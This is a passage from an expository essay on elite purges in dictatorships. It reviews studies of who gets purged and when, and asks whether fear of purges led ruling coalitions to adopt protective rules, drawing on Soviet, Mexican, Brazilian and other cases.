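The results for officers fit the theory well. Officers who had led the plot faced almost five times the risk of being purged as those who hadn't. The gap remained after Goldring and Matthews adjusted for failed coups, length of service and differences between leaders. The estimated yearly risk was then 6.4 per cent for a plotting officer, 4.9 per cent for a civilian who had not plotted and 0.5 per cent for any other officer.

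The prediction about civilian plotters failed, but the test included only nine people, too few to show whether the theory is wrong about them. Five of the eight who escaped expulsion were Czechoslovak communists, whose 1948 coup was largely the work of civilian ministers. Another was Babrak Karmal of Afghanistan, who lost his Politburo seat and went to Prague as ambassador, much as Ammash went to Moscow. Karmal kept a seat on the Central Committee, so he does not count as purged. Counting him would double the rate for civilian plotters to 22 per cent, the highest of the four groups.

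The overall figure of 10.7 per cent probably understates a member's risk of being purged over a whole career. The definition is strict and excludes demotions like Karmal's, as well as five forced resignations. Including the resignations would raise the total to 36 members, or 12.5 per cent. Anyone still in place when the first leader fell also counts as not purged, whatever the next leader did to him. Some first leaders barely had time to expel anyone, including one in Guatemala who lasted two days and one in Brazil who lasted two weeks.

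The sample is not random either, because Goldring and Matthews chose bodies for their variety and for the quality of the surviving records. Dropping any one body hardly changed the results, but that test can't show what happened in regimes that left few records. The label "key plotter" may also reflect some hindsight, since historians might remember a man's part in a coup partly because of his dramatic fall.

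The statistical analysis without control variables has 998 observations, one for each member in each year. There were 31 expulsions, a rate of about 3 per cent a year.

### Founders and latecomers

Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, compared a regime's founders with the people who joined later. They tracked the members of 16 ruling bodies, including the Soviet Politburo, Hitler's cabinet and Chile's junta, until each body ended or until 2020. Leaders purged 91 of the 572 members, or 15.9 per cent. The rate was 31.7 per cent for founders (46 of 145) and 10.5 per cent for later members (45 of 427).

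Length of service was almost unrelated to whether a member was a founder, so longer exposure to the risk of a purge does not explain the gap between founders and other members. The gap also remained when the researchers accounted for age, career background and type of regime. Older members were safer than younger ones, but neither long service nor a military career clearly reduced the risk.

Goldring and Matthews suggest that founders are dangerous to a leader because they bargained for their posts when he badly needed their support. They then filled their ministries with people who owed them their jobs, and they know one another well enough to judge who might join a plot. A latecomer inherits someone else's staff and owes his own job to the leader. This explanation seems right, but the data show only that founders are purged more often, not whether the reason is their following, their bargaining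 power or their friendships.

The study also recorded the worst thing that happened to each purged member within three years of his exit.

| Fate | Founders | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| Prison or house arrest | 23 | 8 |
| No further punishment | 12 | 16 |
| Exile | 9 | 1 |
| Execution | 2 | 20 |

Half of the purged founders went to prison. Goldring and Matthews consider this safer for a leader than leaving rivals free, exiling them or killing them, because a prisoner loses touch with his followers and his friends can still hope for a pardon. Their cases illustrate the risks of the alternatives. Nito Alves, a former minister, was free awaiting a hearing when he organized Angola's failed revolt of 1977. An exile can campaign from abroad, as Trotsky did. Killing rivals can frighten others into acting first. Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers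 in his first cabinet murdered, and in 1979 his nephew, the deputy defence minister, feared that he would be next, overthrew him and had him shot.

The numbers support only part of this argument. Purged founders were clearly more likely to be imprisoned than executed. The evidence that leaders prefer prison to release is weaker, and there is no evidence that they prefer it to exile. The three-year limit also leaves out later executions, such as those of Zinoviev, Kamenev and Rykov, who died about seven to ten years after losing their Politburo seats.

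Stalin's terror may account for many of the 20 executions among later members, because 160 of the 572 people in the study were in the Soviet Politburo.

### When do leaders purge?

Sudduth (2016) argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that leaders purge when a coup would probably fail, because a purge can provoke one. This is nearly the opposite of what one might expect, which is that leaders purge when they feel most threatened.

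Suppose a leader has just taken power. His colleagues would have only a 20 per cent chance of removing him now, because everyone has recently seen how many officers support him. In a few years that support will be less certain, and their chance will rise to 50 per cent. The leader can dismiss enough of them to reduce their future chance to 20 per cent. The rest will accept the purge because they would do just as well by striking later. If he tried to reduce their future chance to 15 per cent, they would strike at once.

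The leader has thus made his colleagues' temporary weakness permanent, so he can give them less. If overthrowing him would be worth 80 to them, they would have demanded 40 with a 50 per cent chance of success, but they will accept 16 with a 20 per cent chance.

In this model, the leader's allies see everything he is doing and still do nothing, which fits the many purges that dictators have announced in public. In Svolik's theory, by contrast, the leader gains power because his allies can't see clearly what he is doing.

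Sudduth counted political removals of officers, security officials and the ministers above them under 438 leaders in 111 countries between 1969 and 2003. At least one such purge took place in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten. Leaders who had come to power in a coup were most likely to purge at the start, when they were unlikely to fall to another coup. For about their first five years, they purged more than other leaders did. Leaders who had taken office in other ways faced a high risk of a coup at the start but carried out few purges. If new leaders purged mainly out of fear of a coup, this second group should have purged more.

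Sudan and Uganda illustrate the difference. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and soon dismissed three of the officers who had installed him. One of them, Major Hashem al-Atta, attempted a coup, but too few officers joined him and Nimeiry had him executed. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, while most of the army still backed Amin. Amin overthrew him in 1971.

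Not all studies find that a leader who takes power in a coup is at first less likely to face another. Goldring and Matthews cite a 1990 study in which a successful coup raised a country's risk of another for up to six years. Sudduth's results are partly consistent with this, because the protection from another coup disappears after about three years.

Founders who get through the early years can still be purged. Goldring and Matthews studied 16 regimes and found little evidence that leaders concentrated their purges of founders at the beginning. Pinochet waited nearly five years before expelling the air force chief, Gustavo Leigh, from Chile's junta. Sudduth's finding that purges peak early concerns armed officials under leaders who took power in a coup, so both findings can be true.

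Some dangerous periods are easier to foresee. *Dominant Party Rule, Elections, and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies* (Kroeger 2018) finds that large cabinet changes tend to follow elections in African autocracies with a dominant party. At other times, the leader has to keep his bargain with the party. Personalist leaders are less bound by such a bargain and replace more of their ministers.

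### After a failed coup

About half of all coup attempts fail, and a failed attempt gives the leader both a motive and an opportunity to purge. Laure Bokobza and four colleagues studied records of more than 23,000 cabinet ministers and found that dictators replaced an extra 8 to 11 per cent of the cabinet in the year after a failed coup (*The Morning After*, JOP Blog).

Vice-presidents, deputy prime ministers and ministers of defence or foreign affairs faced the greatest additional risk, especially if they were new or came from outside the leader's party. A loyal veteran with a minor ministry was no more likely to be purged than in a normal year.

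Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reproduced these results and found that they mostly held up under other statistical methods. In one version that included every control variable and several measures of how leaders guard against coups, the effect on the whole cabinet was no longer statistically significant. They also make clear that this research counts any minister who left the cabinet as "purged", which probably includes some who simply retired.

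In *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, Easton and Siverson (2018) find that leaders who purge after surviving a coup attempt stay in office longer. They argue that the purge removes known and possible rivals and deters new ones. In general, though, dictators who rely on dismissals are more likely to fall. Baturo and Olar estimate that a leader's yearly risk of losing office rises from about 6.5 per cent when he dismisses nobody to 23.5 per cent when he dismisses the whole cabinet, but in their data dismissals after a failed coup are not associated with a higher risk.

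The difference may lie in what the remaining officials conclude. After a failed coup, they can see why their colleagues were removed, and those who had no part in it may feel fairly safe. If dismissals come without an obvious reason, anyone could be next. Leaders who can carry out a purge after a coup attempt may also just be strong enough that they would have lasted anyway.

### Why most departures are not purges

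Baturo and Olar compared cabinet lists from one July to the next under 402 autocratic leaders between 1967 and 2020. In an average year, 22 per cent of ministers left for good and 18 per cent moved to another post or came back after an absence.

Twenty-two per cent a year adds up quickly. If the rate were constant, 78 of 100 ministers would remain after one year, 61 after two, 29 after five and 8 after ten:

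share remaining after n years = (1 − 0.22)ⁿ

This is the risk of leaving the cabinet, which is very different from the risk of prison or death. The count includes ministers who retired, died of natural causes or took another job in the regime. The same measure is 32 per cent in democracies, where ministers are seldom executed. The measure can also miss punishment. In 1977 Nguza Karl-i-Bond, the foreign minister of Zaire, was arrested and sentenced to death. President Mobutu's government commuted the sentence and made him foreign minister again in 1979, so his case appears in the data as a reshuffle.

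If 3 of the 22 percentage points were purges, as in the bodies founded by coups, about 13 of every 100 ministers would be purged within ten years, 79 would leave in some other way and 8 would remain. If those 13 then fared like the purged members of the 16 regimes, about four would go to prison and three would be executed. These numbers combine three different samples, one of them heavily Soviet, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

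The assumption of a constant rate is also wrong, because rates vary between years and between rulers. The average of 22 per cent includes some years in which a leader replaced most of his cabinet, but in the median year only about one minister in seven left.

| Yearly dismissal rate | Where it comes from | Remaining after 5 years | Remaining after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Average for autocracies | 29% | 8% |
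| 18% | Leaders who lasted more than ten years | 37% | 14% |
| 14% | Median for autocracies | 46% | 21% |
| 5% | Top officials under Putin, 1999–2017 | 77% | 60% |

Members of the same cabinet also face different risks. If half of them faced a 4 per cent risk each year and the other half 40 per cent, the average in the first year would still be 22 per cent. But after ten years 34 of 100 would remain, nearly all from the safer half, compared with 8 if everyone faced a 22 per cent risk. The average could therefore greatly overstate or understate a particular minister's risk.

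### What could a member know in advance?

The most exposed people are founders with a following of their own, above all officers who led the seizure of power. A member can usually tell whether he is one of them, but that does not reliably tell him whether he will be purged. In Goldring and Matthews' coup data, the first leader expelled only 14 of the 82 plotting officers, and 17 of the 31 people who lost their places were not plotting officers.

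A leader's own record of purging is probably a better guide. *Purging Militaries* (2021) introduces Sudduth's later dataset, which covers 1,007 removals of officers and security officials under 566 leaders. Most of these leaders never carried out a violent purge, but a few did so repeatedly. Those who purged at least once did so in more than a quarter of their years in power on average. Short tenures explain part of this figure, because a leader who purges once and falls after two years has a rate of 50 per cent. But Sudduth's earlier analysis found that the more purges a leader had carried out, the more likely he was to carry out another.

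A coalition that has just won can't use this guide, since its leader has no record in office. It may not even be clear who the real leader will be. In Baghdad, Saddam, who was not one of the three key plotters of July 1968, outlasted all of them.

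## Has fear of purges led victors to write protective rules?

Members of a new ruling coalition can rarely tell which of them will fall in a later purge. This uncertainty is frightening, but it may help them agree on protective rules, because anyone who could become either jailer or prisoner has a reason to limit what jailers can do. A protective rule, such as a term limit, a veto, a fair trial or a guaranteed exit, limits what the winners of an internal conflict may do to the losers.

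### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, argued that people can agree on rules more easily than on particular decisions. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in the support price of milk because he knows it will cost him money. He might still accept a rule against political interference with any price, since he can't easily work out how it would affect him overall. The more general and permanent a rule is, the harder it is for people to tell whether they will gain from it. Brennan and Buchanan called this a veil of uncertainty. People behind it know who they are, but not which position they will later hold under the rules.

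In one of Brennan and Buchanan's examples, which is very close to a purge, a community picks one member at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of becoming this dictator, but Brennan and Buchanan thought almost any citizen would reject the arrangement because the possible losses far outweigh the expected gains.

A ruling coalition is in a similar position if its members expect one of them to come out on top. Suppose there are five officers. Without a rule, the eventual winner takes 100 and the other four go to prison, which is worth 0 to them. With a rule that lets losers retire on a pension, the winner gets 60 and each loser gets 10. An officer whose chance of winning is q can then expect:

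without the rule: 100q

with the rule: 60q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 50q

An officer gains from the rule if his chance of winning is below 20 per cent. One with a 10 per cent chance can expect 15 with the rule and 10 without it, so he supports it. One with a 40 per cent chance can expect 30 with the rule and 40 without it, so he opposes it, and agreement becomes hard as soon as there is a clear favourite. If all five have the same chance, the rule doesn't change what they get on average, but anyone who fears prison more than he wants power will still want it.

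Brennan and Buchanan weren't claiming that rulers actually behave this way. They were asking whether people could have agreed to the rules they live under, and considered it essentially irrelevant that most states began in conquest. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in the blog post *Magna Carta Club* that most constitutional rules just lock in existing political advantages. His objection seems especially strong for juntas, because the general who commands the capital's garrison usually knows that he is the favourite.

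### Courts as insurance

A party that expects to lose power has a more obvious reason to want protection. *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* (Ginsburg 2002) compares a constitutional court to an insurance policy. Politicians should create one if the probability of losing power, multiplied by the harm they would suffer from losing it, exceeds the disadvantage of having judges who may rule against them. Politicians who are confident of staying in office should prefer not to have one.

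Other scholars had suggested that founders create courts to make their promises credible. If so, smaller parties should demand the strongest courts when they face a dominant party, because they then have the most to fear. If courts are insurance against losing power, a dominant party should resist strong courts, so courts should be weaker where one exists. Ginsburg compared 18 countries, using data from Eastern Europe, and found that strong, independent courts were associated with divided or deadlocked politics, which supports the insurance argument.

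Taraleigh Davis (2024), in *The "Case" for Independent Courts*, argues against Ginsburg's claim that autocrats have no need for judicial review, because an autocrat who loses office may go to prison or die. She studied autocracies between 1960 and 2010 and estimated each ruler's risk of losing power from things he could observe, such as economic crises, unrest and his own age. Rulers at higher risk tended to have more independent courts. Epperly (2019), in *The Political Foundations of Judicial Independence in Dictatorship and Democracy*, argues that political competition affects courts far more in autocracies than in democracies because defeat is more dangerous. The model in Epperly and Zeng's *Supplemental information for "The Demand for Insurance"* includes both the likelihood of a bad outcome and its severity. A dictator with a 10 per cent chance of losing office and being shot might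 therefore want the protection of independent courts more than a prime minister with a 50 per cent chance of going into opposition.

Maria Popova, in *Judges and Politicians* (2012), reaches the opposite conclusion for regimes that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian. She argues that weak incumbents there need obedient judges more than strong incumbents do, so political competition makes courts less independent. A frightened ruler must choose between using the judges against his rivals now and leaving them independent in case he is later put on trial himself. Davis's result also doesn't establish the direction of causation, since independent courts could themselves make a ruler easier to remove. Even an independent court can help the loser of a power struggle only if his enemies bring him before it.

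### Why a leader might want a council that can remove him

A leader may gain from a protective rule even if he expects to win. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, made this argument with a model in which leaders fight for control of an island. His numerical example works as follows:

1. The island yields 90 a year to its ruler. A new challenger arrives about once every five years, and everyone discounts future income at 5 per cent a year.
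2. A leader needs captains to fight for him, and each battle costs a captain 5. The side with more captains is more likely to win, and equal forces have equal chances.
3. The leader expects his rival to bring 30 captains, so he recruits 30 of his own and promises each of them 2.5 a year for as long as he rules. Once he has won, that promise is worth 10 to a captain. Before the battle it is worth 5, because he has only an even chance of winning, and this just covers the cost of fighting.

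The captains' pay comes to 75 a year, which leaves the leader 15. Keeping this bargain is worth 100 to him over time. If he stops paying everyone, he keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. So captains whose only threat is to refuse to fight next time can't make him pay. They can foresee this, so they won't fight for him in the first place.

If the captains meet in a council that can depose him immediately, cheating them is worth nothing, and he will pay. He is better off with a council that could destroy him because he couldn't raise an army without it. The stronger his expected rivals are, the more he needs it:

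| What the captains can do if the leader cheats | Largest rival force against which he can still recruit anyone |
|---|---|
| Only the cheated captain withdraws his support | 12 captains |
| All of them refuse to fight next time | 16 captains |
| All of them remove him at once | 38 captains |

After he wins, the leader would prefer about 23 captains to 30, because the smaller number would raise the value of his position from 100 to about 109. The extra captains are surplus allies in Riker's sense, and they are safe only if the council treats the dismissal of one captain as a threat to all. The leader therefore has the strongest reason to accept a council before his victory, when he still needs people to fight for him.

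Dividing everything equally would also have a drawback. Each recruit would cost the captains more, so they would prefer a group of 22 to one of 30. Members of the smaller group would be better paid but less likely to win.

Myerson's council works only if the captains expect one another to turn against a leader who cheats one of them. If each thinks the rest will stay loyal, the leader can cheat any of them safely. A ruler may also refuse to share even a little power because those who receive it may use it to take the rest, a problem that Egorov and Sonin (2024) describe as a slippery slope in *Authoritarian Institutions*.

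### The Soviet leadership after Stalin

Stalin's last colleagues had good reason to want protection from purges. *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* (Torigian, 2022) describes how Stalin attacked two of his oldest associates, Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, in front of the Central Committee in October 1952. Historians agree that he meant to liquidate the older leaders, but he died in March 1953.

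Beria, who now ran the police, was the first to offer reforms. He released Molotov's wife from prison, banned torture and proposed limits on the Special Council, which sentenced people without trial. These policies were popular, and his colleagues feared that popularity would make him too powerful. They also worried about his control of the police, which gave him his own sources of information and files he could use to ruin them.

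In June 1953 army officers seized Beria at a Kremlin meeting and held him in a military bunker so he couldn't contact his forces. His colleagues didn't let him defend himself before the Central Committee, a right even Stalin's victims in the 1930s had kept, as Torigian points out. A special court then tried him in secret, under a 1934 procedure that allowed no defence lawyer and no appeal, and a general shot him that December.

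Fear first led these men to kill their colleague Beria, who was proposing legal protections. They began to adopt such protections only after they had arrested him. They abolished the Special Council in September 1953, put the police under closer party control, and in 1956 repealed the procedure they had used against him. These changes removed some of the easiest ways to kill a defeated leader, although no law guaranteed that he would live.

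In June 1957 Molotov, the former premier Georgy Malenkov and the veteran Lazar Kaganovich persuaded most of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, to support removing Khrushchev. He replied that only the larger Central Committee could dismiss him. The defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, flew its members to Moscow in military aircraft, and they backed Khrushchev. By Khrushchev's account, Kaganovich then telephoned him and begged not to be treated as people had been under Stalin. Kaganovich was sent to run a factory in the Urals, Malenkov to run a power station in Kazakhstan, and Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador. All three lived past 85. Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out in October 1964, and he lived on a pension until he died in 1971.

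Shared guilt may explain some of this restraint. At the 1957 meeting, Zhukov revealed that Molotov and Kaganovich had joined Stalin in approving more than 38,000 executions. Khrushchev had helped carry out the terror in Moscow and Ukraine, so a public trial would have been dangerous for him too. But the leaders were just as guilty in 1953, and they dealt with this by trying Beria in secret. Guilt is therefore a better explanation for the lack of public trials than for the lack of executions.

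The losers' weakness seems more important. Beria had armed men and secret files, while Molotov in 1957 had neither. Torigian adds that losers in communist parties almost never continue the struggle from outside the party, so the winners had little to fear from leaving them alive. Killing them would also have required a political police force strong enough to arrest senior leaders, and that police force could later have turned on Khrushchev's own supporters. Most likely, fear made the leaders want to stop killing one another, and the losers' weakness let them stop at little risk.

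This restraint was probably still fragile in 1964. Vladimir Semichastny, then head of the KGB, later said he had refused a suggestion from Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, to kill Khrushchev. But Brezhnev had demoted him by then, so Semichastny had a motive to make the story up.

Torigian is sceptical of Myerson's idea that a dictator could strengthen himself by submitting to a council, arguing that it presupposes clear rules and an impartial body to enforce them, and that the Soviet Union had neither. The events of 1957 support Torigian, since a majority of the ruling council voted against its leader, Khrushchev, and lost because he got a different body to decide. However, the captains on Myerson's council can do without an impartial judge if they are able to act together, as Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964.

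After Khrushchev's removal in 1964, the Soviet Central Committee resolved that one man should not again be both party leader and premier. In 1966 the party also dropped Khrushchev's rule that a fixed share of committee members had to be replaced at every election. Senior officials evidently wanted to restrain their leader without limiting their own time in office.

### Mexico, 1928 to 1929

Mexico's revolutionary generals had been fighting over the presidency since they overthrew Carranza in 1920. Álvaro Obregón, who had been president until 1924, had the constitution changed so that he could return. Two generals, Francisco Serrano and Arnulfo Gómez, ran against him in 1927, and the army shot both before the election. Obregón won, but a Catholic militant assassinated him in July 1928, before he could take office.

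Many of Obregón's supporters suspected the outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, of being behind the murder. On 1 September Calles announced that he would not stay in office and that Mexico had to replace rule by strongmen with rule by institutions. He then persuaded the leading generals that none of them should become provisional president, and Congress chose a civilian, Emilio Portes Gil. In March 1929 Calles and his allies founded the National Revolutionary Party, in which the generals and regional bosses would settle the succession among themselves. Some generals rebelled that month, and the government defeated them within about three months.

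Both theories fit this case fairly well. Obregón's death left no general clearly stronger than the rest, so each could see himself losing the next fight. Armed men suspected Calles of murder, which gave him an urgent personal need for insurance. But he was also ambitious, and he dominated the next three presidents from behind the scenes, so it is hard to say how much of his plan came from fear. In 1936 President Lázaro Cárdenas put him on a plane to the United States. Calles lost his power but, unlike Carranza and Obregón, was not killed.

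A general who lost under the new system could hope for a governorship now and a better chance later, which made rebellion less attractive. Egorov and Sonin name Mexico's ruling party as one of the few authoritarian organisations that dealt with the succession problem, which it did by regularly rotating its top leadership from 1930 to 1994.

### Brazil after 1964

The officers who took power in Brazil in 1964 adopted limits on tenure from the start. Five generals held the presidency in turn over 21 years, and none served a second term, although the first had his term extended by a year. A 1965 law also required generals to retire after at most twelve years as generals, which made it harder for a commander to build a lasting personal following.

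In 1977 President Ernesto Geisel dismissed his army minister, Sylvio Frota, who was campaigning to succeed him against Geisel's wishes. Frota tried to rally the other commanders but failed, and he retired and later wrote his memoirs.

Fear of purges explains less in Brazil than in the Soviet Union or Mexico. Brazil's officers wanted to stop any one of them from becoming a strongman and to keep politics from dividing the army, but they had no recent history of killing one another. They also already had ranks, promotion boards and retirement ages, so fixed terms were a small change. Brazil therefore shows that victors can limit their leader without first living through a bloody split, but it is weak evidence that fear of such a split led its officers to do so.

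### What frightened members do instead

Most members who fear a purge have no chance to write rules. Molotov and Mikoyan submitted after Stalin attacked them in 1952. They had no troops and nowhere to go, and they survived only because Stalin died first. Submission can also protect someone the leader sees as harmless, as it did Bazargan, Iran's first revolutionary prime minister.

Fleeing a purge requires a warning and a border within reach. Genrikh Lyushkov, who ran the secret police in the Soviet Far East, had both in June 1938. Moscow had summoned him, and he knew from his own work that such a summons usually meant arrest. He crossed into Japanese-controlled Manchuria, and the police arrested his wife.

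Someone with a regional base may try to protect himself with a private following. General Saturnino Cedillo kept thousands of armed farmers in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí for years after the new party was founded. They made him harder to remove but also gave presidents a reason to want him gone. Cárdenas moved against him in 1938, Cedillo rebelled, and soldiers killed him in January 1939.

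Beria's colleagues chose to strike first because they thought he was growing stronger and that waiting was dangerous. They had help from army officers who hated him, and would probably have had to submit without it, because Beria's men controlled much of the security around them.

A leader who is already stronger than his allies can try to buy them out. In 960 Zhao Kuangyin's soldiers proclaimed him emperor of China, and he founded the Song dynasty. According to the traditional story, he told his leading generals over wine the following year that he could not sleep because their soldiers might make them emperor too, even against their will. He advised them to exchange their commands for land, money and a pleasant old age, and offered marriages between their families and his. The next day they all pleaded illness and resigned.

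Historians doubt that this banquet took place as described, since the surviving accounts were written decades later. But the generals did lose their commands in the palace army, and the emperor did not kill them for having once been dangerous. A buyout like this has its own commitment problem, because a general without troops can't make the emperor keep paying him. The marriages probably helped by giving the imperial family a stake in the generals' fortunes. The generals had also become harmless, so the emperor had little to gain by killing them.

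### Before a split or after one?

The Brazilian officers wrote their rules before any serious split, as did the Sandinistas, who created their nine-man directorate before they took power. Survivors of earlier purges and rebellions wrote the Soviet and Mexican rules. Before a split, members are less sure who will lose, so a rule that protects losers is easier to accept, but they may not yet be frightened enough to write one. Survivors know what they are afraid of, but they also have a better idea of who is strongest, which makes such a rule harder to agree on.

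A split can also remove the people who would have blocked a rule. Several of Mexico's most ambitious generals were dead by the end of 1927, and the rebellion of 1929 drove out more. In Moscow, the leaders could bring the police under control more easily once they had killed the man who ran them. The absence of such opponents may therefore explain the survivors' rules as much as anything the survivors learned.

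These few cases can't show how often fear leads victors to write protective rules, because nobody seems to have counted the coalitions whose members were just as afraid but wrote none.

### Whom did the rules protect?

Most of these rules protected only a small circle of insiders. In Brazil, that circle excluded even some supporters of the coup. In December 1968 the government arrested Carlos Lacerda, a civilian governor who had been one of the coup's loudest backers, and stripped him of his political rights. That same month it suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, for political crimes. Brazil's truth commission later identified 434 people whom the state killed or disappeared under the dictatorship and in the years before it. In Mexico, soldiers murdered dozens of supporters of a defeated opposition candidate in 1930, when the party that had made peace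 among the generals was less than a year old.

Insiders get protection because they have something to bargain with, such as troops or votes in the council. A rule that protects ministers from the leader reduces only the leader's power, whereas protecting the public would also reduce the ministers' own.

Protection spread further in the Soviet Union because Stalin had used the same police, torture and secret tribunals against ministers and ordinary people. When his successors dismantled part of this system to protect themselves, everyone else became safer too. They were also competing for popularity, and local officials reported that citizens warmly welcomed the reforms. But the public never became as safe as the leaders. Soviet courts convicted nearly 2,000 people of anti-Soviet agitation in 1957, the year Khrushchev spared his rivals, and in 1962 troops fired on strikers in Novocherkassk,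 killing more than twenty people.

South Korea went much further in 1987, when the government and the opposition negotiated a new constitution after huge protests against military rule. Roh Tae-woo, a former general who had helped seize power in 1979 and 1980, faced two popular opposition leaders, and none of the three could be sure of winning the presidency. Roh won with less than 37 per cent of the vote. The new constitution created a court to which ordinary citizens could bring complaints. The American Bar Foundation's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2009), which presents Ginsburg's book on the courts of Korea, Taiwan and Mongolia, describes all three courts as becoming a real constraint on government.

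The insurance argument helps explain why this protection was so broad. Politicians who don't know which of them will need a court can't easily reserve it for themselves, so they have to open it to whoever loses. The protesters also mattered because they had forced the government to negotiate. By then, Roh and his fellow officers worried more about losing to the opposition than about purging one another. A rule that protected only members of the ruling group would have been useless to them once they were out of it.

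## When do protective rules hold?

Many dictatorships have rules that ought to protect members of the regime. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) reports that between 40 and 47 per cent of authoritarian regimes since 1945, depending on the period, have had constitutional term limits for the leader, and most have had a legislature. But leaders often override term limits or fill the legislature with loyalists, so officials cannot judge their safety from the written rules alone.

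### Sharing money and sharing power

In an agreement with a possible challenger, a dictator may share spoils such as salaries, houses and government contracts. He may also give the challenger the means to punish him if he takes the spoils back. Meng and colleagues call an agreement power-sharing only if it does both.

The oil-rich monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula give their citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics. A citizen who loses such a job can do nothing about it, and neither can a minister who commands nobody. But a defence minister on the same salary could threaten a coup if he appoints the officers and deals with them directly.

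A court or legislature can also penalize a ruler for breaking a promise, particularly if it has outside support. From the 1890s to the 1960s, the Democratic Party ran the American South as a group of one-party states. These states were still subject to the federal constitution, and they could not risk defying the Supreme Court when it struck down whites-only primaries in 1944. Most dictatorships have no such authority above them. Their members therefore face what Meng and colleagues call a Catch-22, in which the leader's promise to obey an institution is worth little because the institution is weak.

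Suppose a deal is worth 50 to a general if the leader keeps it and nothing if the leader undermines it, while fighting now is worth 30. The general should accept the deal only if the chance that the leader will undermine it is below 40 per cent. After Sudan's army removed the country's ruler in 2019, it promised elections within 39 months, but nothing could force it to keep that promise, and it was still in power in 2022.

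Where institutions are weak, allies need guns to defend their share. But they can also use those guns to overthrow a leader who has kept his word, so he takes a risk by letting them stay armed. A small redistribution of force might make things worse, as raising the threshold for a purge did in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

Some leaders refuse to share power even when sharing it would keep them in office. A ruler who takes 90 a year for ten years before somebody overthrows him collects 900, whereas sharing power and taking 20 a year for thirty safe years would bring him only 600.

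### What regular meetings add

Allies who can punish a leader still need to know when he has cheated them. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, explain how councils, parties and legislatures can help:

1. In good years the government has something to share, and in a crisis it has nothing. The leader knows which kind of year it is, but his allies don't.
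2. An ally who receives nothing therefore can't tell a crisis from a theft.
3. As in Svolik's earlier model, the allies can't let every suspicious sign pass, so some of their rebellions are mistakes. If one year in five is a real crisis, even a perfectly honest leader will pay nothing in about two years out of ten, and risk a rebellion each time.
4. A council that meets regularly under fixed rules lets the allies see the government's true position. They will also notice if the leader cancels its meetings or breaks its rules.
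5. The allies can now save their threat for real cheating. An honest leader is safer, and a dishonest one has more reason to behave.

The last step fails if the allies could not carry out the threat. Each of them has to guess how many others would join a rebellion, because the leader will punish those who join one that fails, and those who back a leader who falls get nothing. In the model, an ally joins when a challenger's offer looks better to him than

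ρ × (b + r)

Here b is what the leader pays each ally, r is the punishment for a failed rebellion, and ρ (rho) is the share of allies who must join for it to succeed. The formula comes from considering an ally who is exactly undecided about joining and has no idea how many others will join. If success takes half of them, he gives the rebellion an even chance of failing.

Suppose b is 10 and r is 20. If a rebellion needs half of the allies, each will join for an offer above 15, or above 10 if the leader has stopped paying. If the leader becomes so strong that a rebellion needs 90 per cent of them, those figures rise to 27 and 18. A strong leader who cheats everybody is then safer than a weaker one who pays in full, because the allies need an offer above 18 to rebel rather than 15, and a council that exposes his cheating may not help them.

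Boix and Svolik tested both parts of the theory on data from many dictatorships. They expected leaders to abandon institutions when power shifted in the leaders' favour. They had no direct measure of power inside a ruling group, so they used as substitutes the end of the Cold War and the concentration of a country's exports in a few goods, which can give a leader money he controls himself. Both were related to the existence of legislatures in the predicted direction. Leaders with such institutions also lasted longer and were less likely to fall in an economic downturn.

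The result on downturns is more informative because the theory specifically predicts that a council will help most when money runs out and allies begin to suspect theft. The other result might arise because secure leaders both survive longer and hold more meetings, whatever the meetings achieve. But export concentration and the Cold War affected more than the balance between leaders and their allies, so this evidence is only suggestive.

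The Soviet Politburo fits the theory well. It met regularly in the 1920s, when Stalin's colleagues could still have united against him. By the late 1930s the full Politburo rarely met, and Stalin made decisions with a few members of his choosing.

### Parties that control careers

A leader has little reason to reward people who are no threat to him. *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) shows why this makes loyalty a poor strategy. Suppose the leader's office is worth 100, and an ally who conspires has a 30 per cent chance of taking it but loses 15 organising and carrying out the plot. His expected gain from conspiring is 15 (30 per cent of 100, minus 15). If he stays loyal and harmless, the leader can give him nothing and he can't respond, so he should conspire. The leader can't solve this with a single large payment, because a rival strong enough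 to win can take the money and rebel anyway.

A party can make loyalty worthwhile if it controls appointments and its members expect it to last. Suppose a loyal member has an even chance of a career worth 40. Loyalty is then worth 20 to him, which is more than he expects from plotting. The leader may still purge people occasionally, but if members come to think their chance has fallen to 30 per cent, loyalty is worth only 12 and plotting looks better. The party therefore limits how many people a prudent leader removes, though it doesn't protect any particular member.

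Protective rules hold only if the leader gives up some control over appointments. Magaloni argues that Mexico's generals believed Calles's offer of a shared party only because he also ruled out his own re-election.

Elections with several parties can strengthen members further, even if the ruling party always wins, since a powerful member can threaten to leave and run against the leader. This is much less dangerous than a coup, so the leader has to take the threat more seriously. The regime itself may pay for it, because rulers who allow other parties last less long than those who don't. Magaloni compared how long different types of dictatorship survived between 1950 and 2000:

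| Type of regime | Chance of lasting more than ten years | Time until half had ended |
|---|---|---|
| One legal or effective party | 95% | About 30 years |
| Several parties, one of them dominant | About 75% | About 20 years |
| Military | Under 10% | About 5 years |

The gap between party and military regimes is very large, but the classification may exaggerate it. Magaloni counts a regime as military while an active officer heads the government, so a general who retires and founds a party can end one regime and start another while staying in power. The table also gives the survival of regimes, and many members did not last as long as their regimes. Magaloni accepts that a successful party may first go through a period of heavy purging, and gives Stalin and Mao as examples.

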